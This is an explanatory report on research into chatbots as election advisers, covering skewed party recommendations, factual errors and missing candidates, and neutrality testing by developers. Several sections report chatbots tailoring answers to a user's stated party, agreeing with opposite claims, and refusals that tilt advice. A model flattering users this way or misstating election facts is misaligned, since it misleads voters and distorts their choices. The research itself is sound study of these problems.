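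Miyazaki and Hall suspect that the models' sources are the cause. The Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (Red Flag), on a fully open website, with a masthead, signed editorials and articles in the usual news format. To protect their copyright, major Japanese newspapers have posted notices against AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. A model that searches for election news may therefore find the party's version of events more easily than an independent one, and treat it as journalism.

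Some of the evidence supports this. The party's website was the second most cited by both GPT-5 Mini and the web-only Grok. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and newspapers in only 13%. The researchers also had the models label 30 web addresses as news or public relations, and ran this test 100 times. The models almost always labelled the major newspapers and broadcasters as news, but under some conditions they also gave certain party pages that label nearly every time. The label is arguable for Akahata, which is both a newspaper and a party's mouthpiece.

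Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Hall's university, attributes the results to which sources the models can access. The researchers' own follow-up tests make that hard to accept as the whole explanation. On 11 March they repeated the experiment with web search switched off, and left-leaning opinions still raised the Communist share in all four models tested. The effect became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. Six days later they tried the companies' newest models with smaller samples. On average, a left-leaning opinion raised the Communist share by 56 points in GPT-5.4 with search and 60 without, by 46 and 40 in Grok 4.20, and by 43 and 42 in Claude Opus 4.6. (Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every request without search.)

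A preference that persists without search cannot come from search alone. A second difficulty is that Grok relied on national newspapers more than any other model that cited its sources, yet still produced some of the largest shifts towards the Communists. Its citations also suggest that the newspapers' barriers were far from complete. Miyazaki and Hall themselves write that models would lose these sources if publishers enforced the barriers broadly.

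Open party pages could still have influenced the models during training. Developers gather text from the same web, and years of free Akahata articles may have led the models to associate pacifism with the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall did not test this. They also did not remove the party's website from the search results to see whether the recommendations changed, which would be the most direct check on the retrieval explanation. That explanation is most convincing for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the effect shrank without search. Hall expects parties to start writing web pages for AI systems to read, as they once learned to write for search engines.

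Access to X made much less difference. It changed no party's share by more than two points. Reiwa Shinsengumi, a radical left party, gained the most, though many American observers would have expected X to push the advice to the right.

### Parties that go missing

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes a test by Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues at a Danish national centre for AI in society. They took candidates' answers to an election questionnaire, presented them as the views of fictitious voters and asked several chatbots to recommend a party. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and the free-market Liberal Alliance on the right. Some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, all of which are right of centre.

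Brandl's team also had the models fill in such a questionnaire themselves. Their answers placed them at the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and a green party called the Alternative. But the three parties the models over-recommended included neither of these, and one was on the right. A chatbot's own answers to political questions, which many studies of bias measure, may be a poor guide to which party it will recommend to someone else.

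The Berlin-based campaign group Liberties tested whether chatbots could recognise Hungarian parties from their own positions. For *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), researchers copied the exact positions of five parties from a draft of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian VAA, and presented each set to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as one voter's opinions. In half the requests they asked for advice on whom to vote for, and in the other half for a percentage match with each party. They repeated each request ten times, which gave 200 answers. The preliminary report concentrates on the two largest parties.

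Gemini picked Fidesz, the governing party, for the Fidesz profile in all ten requests for advice, but it picked Tisza, the main challenger, for the Tisza profile only once. ChatGPT picked Fidesz for the Fidesz profile five times out of ten and never picked Tisza for the Tisza profile. In half of its answers to the Tisza profile, it presented a small party, the Democratic Coalition (DK), as the closest match. The percentages also varied between answers. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialists at 25–35% in one answer and at 60–70% in another.

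Each cell has only ten answers, but the difference between zero or one success and ten is too large to be luck. The most likely cause is outdated information. Tisza became a major force only in 2024, and the chatbots also kept discussing parties that were no longer in the race, such as Momentum, as one would expect from a model relying on data from earlier elections. Liberties does not report whether either chatbot searched the web, so this remains a guess. In February 2026, a regional broadcaster in the Netherlands found the same kind of error in a voting aid, which recommended parties that were not standing. Answering questions from MPs in the lower house, the Dutch government discussed a voting aid that runs on Claude and wrote that even very strict instructions do not make the answers of such tools reliable (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

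### Is it a left-wing bias?

| Country | Source of the voters' views | Named too often | Named too rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Typical profiles for each party | PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA | BBB, CDA, SGP, DENK |
| Japan | One opinion, or none | Communist Party | Other left-wing parties |
| Denmark | Candidates' answers | Red–Green Alliance, Moderates, Liberal Alliance | Conservatives, Venstre, Denmark Democrats |
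| Hungary | Exact party positions | DK, parties not standing | Tisza |
| Germany | Answers of real voters | AfD | Die Linke, BSW |

The results fit the label "left-wing bias" fairly well in Japan but poorly in the other countries. The Dutch and German chatbots recommended far-right parties to too many voters, and the Danish ones favoured particular parties on the left, in the centre and on the right. In most of the tests, the chatbots got the voter's general direction right but then repeatedly chose the same party from that side. They recommended the PVV to Dutch right-wing voters, the Communists to Japanese pacifists and DK to Hungarian opposition voters. Which party they favour seems to depend on local circumstances, such as how much has been written about it and when. Chatbots can also overlook a party that fits neither side. Gemini hardly ever named the BSW in the table, a German party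 that combines left-wing economics with restrictive views on immigration, and recommended the AfD to a good part of the BSW's expected voters.

Refusals can also tilt the advice. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 21% of right-leaning opinions and 16% of left-leaning ones. It also declined for 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. Claude Opus 4.6, tested without search, refused all the voters who had stated no opinion and no others.

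### What counts as a correct recommendation

The studies' findings are only as reliable as the benchmarks used to judge the chatbots. The strongest evidence of error comes from profiles that copy a party's positions exactly. Any sensible matching rule gives such a profile a perfect score for that party, however it weights the issues, so a chatbot that repeatedly recommends another party has failed. Chatbots did this with profiles matching Tisza in Hungary and the CDA and BBB in the Netherlands.

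Agreement with a VAA is less decisive, because two reasonable rules can pick different parties for the same voter. The rule is also not always public. Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026) needed a freedom of information request to examine the inner workings of the Kandidattest, a popular Danish VAA run by a major news outlet. In the German study, the expert model depends on where a panel of specialists placed the parties in 2024, before the campaign. If Gemini placed the CDU/CSU differently on immigration, it might have been wrong or using newer information. The disagreement would hardly matter for a voter who stands almost midway between two parties.

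These benchmarks also all leave out tactical voting. Liberties criticises both chatbots for treating voting as purely a comparison of opinions and seldom mentioning local contests or a party's chances. DK was at risk of missing the 5% threshold for entering parliament, so even a voter who agreed with it might have preferred a party that was more likely to win seats. A chatbot that gave this advice would have lost marks, because the tests count only matching views. Taylor and Siebelink, the Californian voters, asked Claude for this kind of strategic help.

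### Search, versions and batches

Some of the differences between countries may come from whether the researchers had the models search the web. Miyazaki and Hall told the models to search. The Danish team tested only what the models had learned in training, mostly from English-language sources, and Atkinson and Saproza's prompt did not ask Gemini to look anything up. A voter who uses a chatbot with search may get better information about a new party, or more of one party's own publicity.

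The model version can matter as much as the company. When a simulated Japanese voter wanted to move away from nuclear power, the share of GPT-4o Mini's recommendations that went to the Communist Party rose by 75 points, compared with 28 for its successor, GPT-5 Mini. On company donations, GPT-5 Mini's share rose more. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to the next, although the general pattern in Japan persisted in the newest models of March 2026. Miyazaki and Hall reached the models through the programming interfaces sold to developers, where the public app's standing instructions do not apply, whereas Liberties used the public websites, as a voter would.

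The German study gave Gemini 20 voters in each file, and nobody has measured how this batching affected the results. Gemini may have compared the voters with each other or applied one rough rule to the whole table, and the prompt forbade it to add any comment. Atkinson and Saproza chose batching as a compromise because separate requests for each voter would have taken too long. When they ran the whole exercise a second time, each party's share was practically identical, but only 85% of voters got the same party as before.

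The large number of requests in these studies can also mislead. Miyazaki and Hall's 36,300 requests contain only 24 different opinions. The results show precisely how the models respond to those 24 short statements, but they give much less information about how the models would respond to the variety of things Japanese voters might type.

### How far simulated voters resemble real ones

Few people agree with a party's entire programme or would describe themselves to a chatbot as an 8 out of 11 on immigration. Real voters leave things out, contradict themselves and ask follow-up questions. In Denmark, candidates' answers were used as voters' views, but candidates have probably thought more about politics than most voters and have a party line to follow. The German study comes closest to real opinions, but even its respondents never spoke to Gemini.

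Real users also have earlier chats that can affect the advice they get. At the Dutch broadcaster BNR, 47 staff members asked four chatbots to recommend one party. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* reports that ChatGPT recommended the liberal party D66, that Grok usually chose the conservative-liberal VVD, and that Gemini's advice varied, partly with the user's earlier chats. Copilot declined to answer. D66 and the VVD both came first much less often in the data protection authority's test. BNR's staff don't represent the electorate, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that chatbots mostly recommended the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA to Dutch users.

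Most of the tests also pressed the chatbot to name a party. The Japanese prompt required a party on the first line, and the German one demanded only a single party name. When the Princeton researchers had real people ask ChatGPT for voting advice, it almost never gave an outright recommendation. Liberties phrased its questions more naturally, and ChatGPT usually responded with an analysis instead of an instruction, sometimes after first declining to choose. The analysis still steered the reader towards some parties and left others out. The forced choices therefore show which party a chatbot leans towards, but they exaggerate how often it would name that party to a voter.

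A simulated voter also cannot ignore the advice, as many real voters presumably do. Simon's later summary of the Hungarian study, *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, does not claim that the chatbots affected the outcome. Tisza won a two-thirds majority, although ChatGPT had never picked it for the simulated Tisza supporters.

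## Errors, omissions and tailoring in chatbots' answers to voters

Voters who ask a chatbot about an election are far more likely to get an explanation than the name of a party. That explanation can mislead them by including false or outdated information, leaving out a candidate, or emphasizing whatever suits the person asking. Chatbots have become fairly reliable on simple matters such as registration deadlines, but they still make many mistakes about individual races and candidates. Voters are also unlikely to notice omissions or tailored emphasis.

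### How often the facts are wrong

In 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* asked five models 26 questions and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One of the inaccurate answers, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found far fewer errors. The American non-profit put standard questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, and checked the answers against official state websites. In September and October 2025, it collected 497 answers about how to register and when the elections were. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 answers to a wider range of questions, such as how to vote by mail and who was running for governor, and found no errors.

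The finding of zero errors somewhat overstates Google's accuracy, because during the second round Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers consisted of nine words and some links, so they contained almost nothing that could be wrong. But ChatGPT kept writing full answers, and the researchers found no errors in those either.

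The startup Forum AI found many more errors when it tested four chatbots with 3,136 prompts on politics, the economy, healthcare and other news topics. According to its report, *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the rate for election questions at nearly 36%. Forum AI's report gives a rate of about one in three for "voting-relevant topics", which include Iran, the economy and AI. If both figures describe the same answers, they partly measure how accurate chatbots are on news in general.

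Forum AI also reports that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed, but that figure counts answers that leaned to one side or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, as well as factual errors. The answers were graded by AI models, which Forum AI adjusted until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. The remaining 14% disagreement is higher than ChatGPT's error rate, though agreement on accuracy alone may have been higher than 86%. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would welcome the opportunity to review the underlying data.

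Shortly before the midterms, The Washington Post asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides. One from ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none, and one from Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with suppliers of election data did not prevent such errors.

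In 48% of cases, the chatbots also failed to say which congressional district an address was in. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) apparently treats this figure as the rate at which chatbots get basic information wrong. This slightly overstates the finding, since a guide that names no district is incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

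It may seem odd that one test finds no errors and another finds them in a third of answers. Part of the reason is that Forum AI counts answers with at least one error, which penalises long answers. If each claim has the same chance p of being false, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains an error with this probability:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of a chatbot's claims are false, an answer with three claims has a 6% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance. A reply about a registration deadline may contain only a few claims, while a guide to a whole ballot contains dozens. The deadline is also on an official website, but to answer a question about Iran or healthcare premiums, the chatbot draws on many sources of uneven quality.

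Voters' other sources make mistakes too, and few of these tests compare chatbots with those sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories from foreign influence campaigns about three-quarters of the time. One interviewee said a teacher would be ecstatic if students did that well with an ordinary search engine. Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist, said in the article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that he is now less sure because the AI tools are increasingly accurate.

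No voters took part in these tests, so the error rates cannot show whether anyone believed a wrong answer or voted differently because of it. Some errors would probably do little harm. For example, a Missourian who had read about the imaginary Senate race would see that it wasn't on the ballot. A mistake about a candidate's record is more dangerous because voters couldn't discover it from the ballot.

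### False and outdated statements

Voters need a reason to doubt a false statement before they will check it. In Forum AI's test, Gemini gave the 2026 increase in Arkansas premiums for Affordable Care Act health plans as 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. A voter angry about healthcare costs would have no obvious reason to question such a precise figure. Claude attributed two recent remarks about campaign strategy to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, but anyone who knew of his death could have spotted that mistake.

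Voters can't always catch a chatbot's errors by following its links, since the linked site may contain the same error. The Post found that chatbots often went wrong because they cited websites with incorrect information, and that these sites also seemed to have used AI to produce it.

Chatbots can also make false statements about what a party stands for. For *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) collected 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, the VAA run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The parties had answered each statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". In January 2025, the researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere which answer a given party had chosen. The models did worst on the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats, the two big parties of the centre. Perhaps the answers of parties further from the centre are easier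 to guess from their reputations. All six models are now old and had no documents to search, so current chatbots with search may do much better.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. When the German broadcaster DW tested AI assistants in 2025, one of them named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Most Germans would notice that error, but they would be less likely to notice if a chatbot missed a local candidate's withdrawal or a changed deadline. Because outdated statements used to be true, a quick search might lead voters to an old page that agrees with the chatbot. The page's date is then the best clue that the information is no longer correct.

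### Missing candidates and missing links

States United recorded no errors in chatbots' answers in early 2026, but it found many omissions. Its researchers marked an answer inaccurate only if it stated something wrong, so a list that named four real candidates and left out five others counted as accurate but incomplete.

ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and Google's were incomplete 44.4% of the time when it wrote a summary. The samples were small, and the published percentages fit 16 incomplete lists out of 18 for ChatGPT and 4 out of 9 for Google. Neither system ever listed all the candidates in Arizona, the hardest state, which had at least nine declared candidates and more still filing. ChatGPT did better on less crowded races, giving incomplete lists for 35.7% of questions about attorney general and 28.6% of those about secretary of state.

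States United calls omitting candidates a structural weakness, because the systems rely on old training data and occasional searches while candidates enter and leave races. But states publish official candidate lists, so a chatbot that checked them each time could avoid most omissions. The systems instead relied heavily on Wikipedia. ChatGPT averaged more than five Wikipedia links per answer about candidates for governor.

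A missing candidate is very hard to detect from the answer alone, because a list of four names looks as complete as a list of nine. The voter would have to compare the list with the official one, but the systems almost never linked to a state election site when asked about candidates. ChatGPT mentioned such a site in 39.4% of its answers across all questions, and in 88.2% when asked for the nearest polling place, probably because it could not answer that question without the voter's address.

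Google's AI Overview mentioned a state site in 55.6% of its answers until about 2 February 2026, when the format changed. After that, none of the answers that contained only links mentioned one. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, and some led to state websites, but without any text indicating which link to trust. The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its answer listed accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. This is weak evidence of the company's motives, since a model can generate a plausible reason without having any information about the decision.

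### Answers that change with the asker

The fourth fault, emphasis that flatters the user, can occur even when every sentence in an answer is true. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) report asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the healthcare debate in the United States before 2024. They asked on 11 August, during the 2024 presidential campaign, and the model's answers put the user's stated party first. When they added "I am a Democrat", the answer began with Democrats' support for wider access and affordability and later said that Medicare for All, a plan for public insurance, had gained traction. When they added "I am a Republican", it listed lower costs and consumer choice among Republicans' priorities and mentioned health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits.

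The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, for a total of 12,606 prompts. Some versions stated the user's party, sex or ethnicity, and others gave instructions such as "explain your reasoning". The team gave these prompts to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers, according to MIT News.

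Nobody could read that many answers, so a program turned each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. For two such lists, u and v, the researchers calculated:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The fraction measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Answers with the same meaning have a distance near 0, and unrelated ones near 1. When the researchers changed only the user's stated identity, the average distance between answers was at least about 0.08. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed most, and GPT-4's usually changed least. GPT-4o's answers were particularly sensitive to the user's party.

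A distance of 0.08 is hard to interpret. Some of it is noise, because the models' answers to the same question varied from day to day. The measure also does not distinguish flattery from harmless rewording. The researchers asked for at most 100 words and cut off longer answers, so a point missing from the Republican's version might have come up later. They also used the companies' developer interfaces, and the chatbots that voters use may behave differently.

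Daily testing revealed changes that a single test would have missed. On 3 September 2024, the answers of several GPT and Claude models shifted, and the researchers could not trace this to any known update. After that date, a typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no web access, still said it was not confirmed that Kamala Harris would be a nominee, although the Democrats had nominated her on 5 August. One of the researchers, Chara Podimata, is now studying answers about the 2026 elections with two colleagues. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they consider it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

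A stated identity has a much larger effect when the question asks for the model's own view. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions that strongly divide Democrats and Republicans. They counted how often each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats.

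| What the prompt said about the asker | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican label had a far bigger effect than the Democratic one, partly because a model whose answers already match Democrats' on three-quarters of the questions cannot move much further left. Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the models were inferring who was asking. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time even when the prompt gave no identity. In another check, the models nearly always identified the asker as a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. A voter's ordinary question provides different clues, so these percentages may not apply to conversations about a ballot.

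Researchers disagree about whether to call this sycophancy. Batzner and colleagues prompted models with the name and party of a leading German politician, introduced by either "I am" or "You are". The results were almost the same, although models that were flattering the user would be expected to change their answers more in the first case. The researchers therefore prefer the term "persona-based steerability", meaning that a model adopts the views of whoever the prompt describes. The effect also varied by company. With a Christian Democratic politician in the prompt, agreement with that party rose by more than 24% in GPT-4o but by little more than 2% in Claude 3 Sonnet.

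This distinction matters more to developers, who need to know the cause to fix the problem, than to voters, who get an answer shaped by their party label either way. Sometimes the wording of the prompt alone changes the answer. Forum AI gave four chatbots the statement that voter ID laws protect democracy and then the statement that they threaten it, and ChatGPT agreed with both.

The quality of an answer can also depend on the user. According to MIT News' *Study* (2026), MIT researchers found that leading models were less accurate for people with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States. The study did not concern elections, but if the pattern holds there, the voters who most need help with a ballot may get the least accurate answers.

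Tailoring is the hardest of the four faults to detect, because voters don't see the answers other people would get. A suspicious voter could ask the same question in a new conversation while claiming to support the other party, but few people are likely to do this. Sarah Cen, who led the 2024 study, puts more of the responsibility on developers. She told Fortune (2025) that a chatbot might do better starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the conversation shape what follows. A voter who then asked for more about drug prices would at least know why the next answer focused on them.

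## What political neutrality can mean for a chatbot, and how it is tested

Sarah Cen suggests that chatbots start by giving every voter the same generic answer, but developers would still have to decide what that answer says. Most AI companies say it should be neutral. But "neutral" has at least five meanings in this debate, and an answer that is neutral in one sense is often not neutral in another. Tests of political bias usually measure only one or two of these senses, so the same company's models can look almost perfectly balanced in one test and clearly left-leaning in another.

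### One ballot question, five kinds of neutrality

In a more detailed version of the earlier hypothetical, a town votes on borrowing money for new school buildings, and polls put support for the loan at 70%. The town's auditor expects it to cost the average household 90 dollars a year, but opponents say 400 in their leaflet. Supporters promise better exam results in theirs, for which there is little evidence. A resident asks a chatbot whether to vote for the loan.

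The chatbot could *refuse to answer* and link to the official voter pamphlet. It could be *even-handed* and give opposing views equal depth, effort and quality of argument. It could give each side *space in proportion* to its public support or to the evidence for its claims. It could aim for *accuracy regardless of whom it helps* and correct every false claim, even if they all come from one side. Or it could aim for *equal effect*, so that its answer wins no more votes for one side than for the other.

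| Kind of neutrality | What the resident reads about the 400-dollar cost | What the resident reads about exam results |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Even-handedness | The opponents' argument, in full | The supporters' argument, at the same length |
| Space by public support | A short mention, as only 30% oppose the loan | A long passage, as 70% support it |
| Space by evidence | Almost nothing | Very little |
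| Accuracy | A correction to 90 dollars | A warning that the claim is unproven |
| Equal effect | A correction mild enough not to help the loan overall | A warning strong enough to offset the correction |

The sharpest conflict is between accuracy and equal effect. Suppose 1,000 undecided residents read the accurate answer. The corrected cost moves 60 of them towards "yes", and the warning about exam results moves 20 towards "no". The loan gains a net 40 votes from an answer with no false or slanted sentences. To cancel this gain, the chatbot would have to play down the auditor's figure, and leaving out a relevant fact to steer a vote comes close to manipulation. Refusing to answer also has an effect, because residents who believed the opponents' leaflet will go on believing it.

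Even-handedness and accuracy are easier to combine. Andrew Hall, the Stanford researcher who worked on the Japanese study, told the Washington Post that most political questions are a matter of taking the facts and then adding your values (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A chatbot could therefore correct the cost first and then be even-handed about whether new buildings are worth 90 dollars a year. This works less well when the two sides also disagree about which facts matter.

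### Is complete neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, draw on political philosophy to argue that no AI system can be completely neutral. Their main argument has four steps:

1. To be politically neutral is to favour no political viewpoint over another.
2. Any answer to a political question takes some position. Moderate views are a position too, so there is no neutral point between left and right, and even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility.
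3. Saying nothing is no way out, because inaction favours the stronger side.
4. Therefore a chatbot favours some viewpoint whatever it does with a political question.

They add that nobody could confirm complete neutrality even if a chatbot achieved it. If neutrality depends on consequences, these are too uncertain to measure fully, and if it depends on intentions, outsiders cannot see them. Neutrality is also technically difficult because models pick up leanings in training and their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Because of this variation, a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular voter a slanted answer.

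Step 2 is convincing for "Is the school loan a good idea?" but much less so for "Where can I vote?" Fisher and colleagues seem to accept this, since their test of chatbots expected plain answers to 44 questions from official voting websites. Step 3 depends on the circumstances. If a chatbot declines to discuss a contest for judge, the better-known candidate probably benefits, but a voter who then reads the official pamphlet may learn more about the lesser-known one.

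The argument shows that no answer can be neutral in every sense at once, but a chatbot could still be neutral in one particular sense. For example, a developer can compare the essays a chatbot writes for and against the loan, and train it until the two are about equally good. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that a narrower neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. This neutrality only forbids justifying political principles by claiming that one idea of the good life is better than others.

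They argue that neutrality, though impossible to achieve fully, comes in degrees, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern a single answer, three concern a system's behaviour across many answers, and one concerns all the AI systems people can choose from.

| Level | Technique | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to discuss the loan | Users may miss information they need |
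| Answer | Avoidance | Explaining how school loans work in general | A bare fact can sound like an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Setting out all reasonable views of the loan | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | Taking a side and labelling the answer as slanted | The slant can still influence the reader |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Giving everyone the same answer | No room for personal advice |
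| System | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring the user's own leaning | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering chatbots with different leanings | Contradictory answers can confuse users |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are near opposites. If mirroring the user counts as neutral, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet was neutral when it opened with Democratic priorities for a Democrat and Republican ones for a Republican, which stretches the word very far. But Fisher and colleagues are right that a chatbot can't recommend a candidate without knowing something about the user. Voting advice applications (VAAs) offer a way around this conflict by applying the same rule to everyone, so the results differ only because users' opinions do.

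Fisher and colleagues also question whether complete neutrality is desirable. The quality of available information can differ between political viewpoints, so a chatbot that treated them all equally might have to rely on worse sources for some. Long lists of opposing views can overload readers, and equal treatment can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one.

### The same difficulty in voting websites

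A fixed, public rule does not make a voting website neutral in every sense either, as the makers of VAAs discovered long before anyone asked a chatbot for advice. In the example with rent control, schools and road tolls, the match changes with the rule, and it also changes with the choice of questions:

| Method | Party A | Party B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance on all three issues (lower is better) | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | B |
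| Number of exact agreements (higher is better) | 2 | 0 | A |
| Total distance without road tolls (lower is better) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | A |

If the makers of the website drop the question on road tolls to shorten the questionnaire, they may never notice that party A gains a match, even though neither the voter nor the parties have changed their views.

In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) used the opinions of Belgian voters to simulate 500,000 versions of a voting aid application, each with a different selection of 36 statements from a pool. The selection had a considerable effect on the advice. Different selections favoured different parties, even though every version applied its matching rule correctly.

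In *The Design Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) recalculated the advice for users of the Dutch StemWijzer, applying several matching methods to the same answers. They found that most users would have received different advice under another method. How often each party came out on top also depended heavily on the method.

These results are a further reason not to call a chatbot biased merely because it disagrees with a VAA. They also apply to chatbots' explanations, because a chatbot that compares two candidates on housing, tax and crime has chosen those topics, just as a VAA's makers choose their statements. Unlike a VAA, the chatbot may choose different topics for the next voter.

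### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

Developers mostly test for even-handedness, which they can measure from the text of the answers alone. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The company wrote each set to range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for instance, the neutral prompt asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative prompt says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

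A second model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better, though even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standards did not score zero. Among the older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

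OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. A voter can learn little from this figure about what to expect, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. In the largest collection of ChatGPT conversations that Zu examined, about 0.16% concerned elections or voting. If ChatGPT's overall traffic is similar, and if all the biased responses were about elections, they could make up as many as 6% of the answers on that subject. The true share is probably much lower, because answers on other subjects, such as abortion or the police, can also be biased.

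The test also leaves out web search, because separate systems handle retrieval and the choice of sources. So it doesn't cover one of the main ways one-sided material reaches a voter who asks about a current candidate.

Anthropic measures more directly how a model treats opposing requests. Its paired-prompt test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. A grading model compares the two answers. If one request gets three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair fails. The grader also records whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments and whether the model refuses.

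The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading in 2025 and gave the two highest scores to competitors, which weakens the suspicion that it favoured its own family. It agreed with GPT-5 about 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share blind spots. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5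 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

A high score means that people on opposite sides would get help of about the same quality, but each answer could still be one-sided. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model tested, but did so in only 46% of its responses. Two equally misleading essays could also pass as even-handed, because the score is based on similar treatment and not on a check of every fact. The test covers one short prompt and one answer at a time, so it can't detect bias that builds up over a long conversation about a ballot. The comparison between companies is also somewhat uneven, because Claude ran with its usual system prompt while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

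### What readers and reporters see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested AI models for political slant by asking ordinary people to judge their answers. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments, comparing pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works, reports that they perceived nearly all the models' answers this way on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

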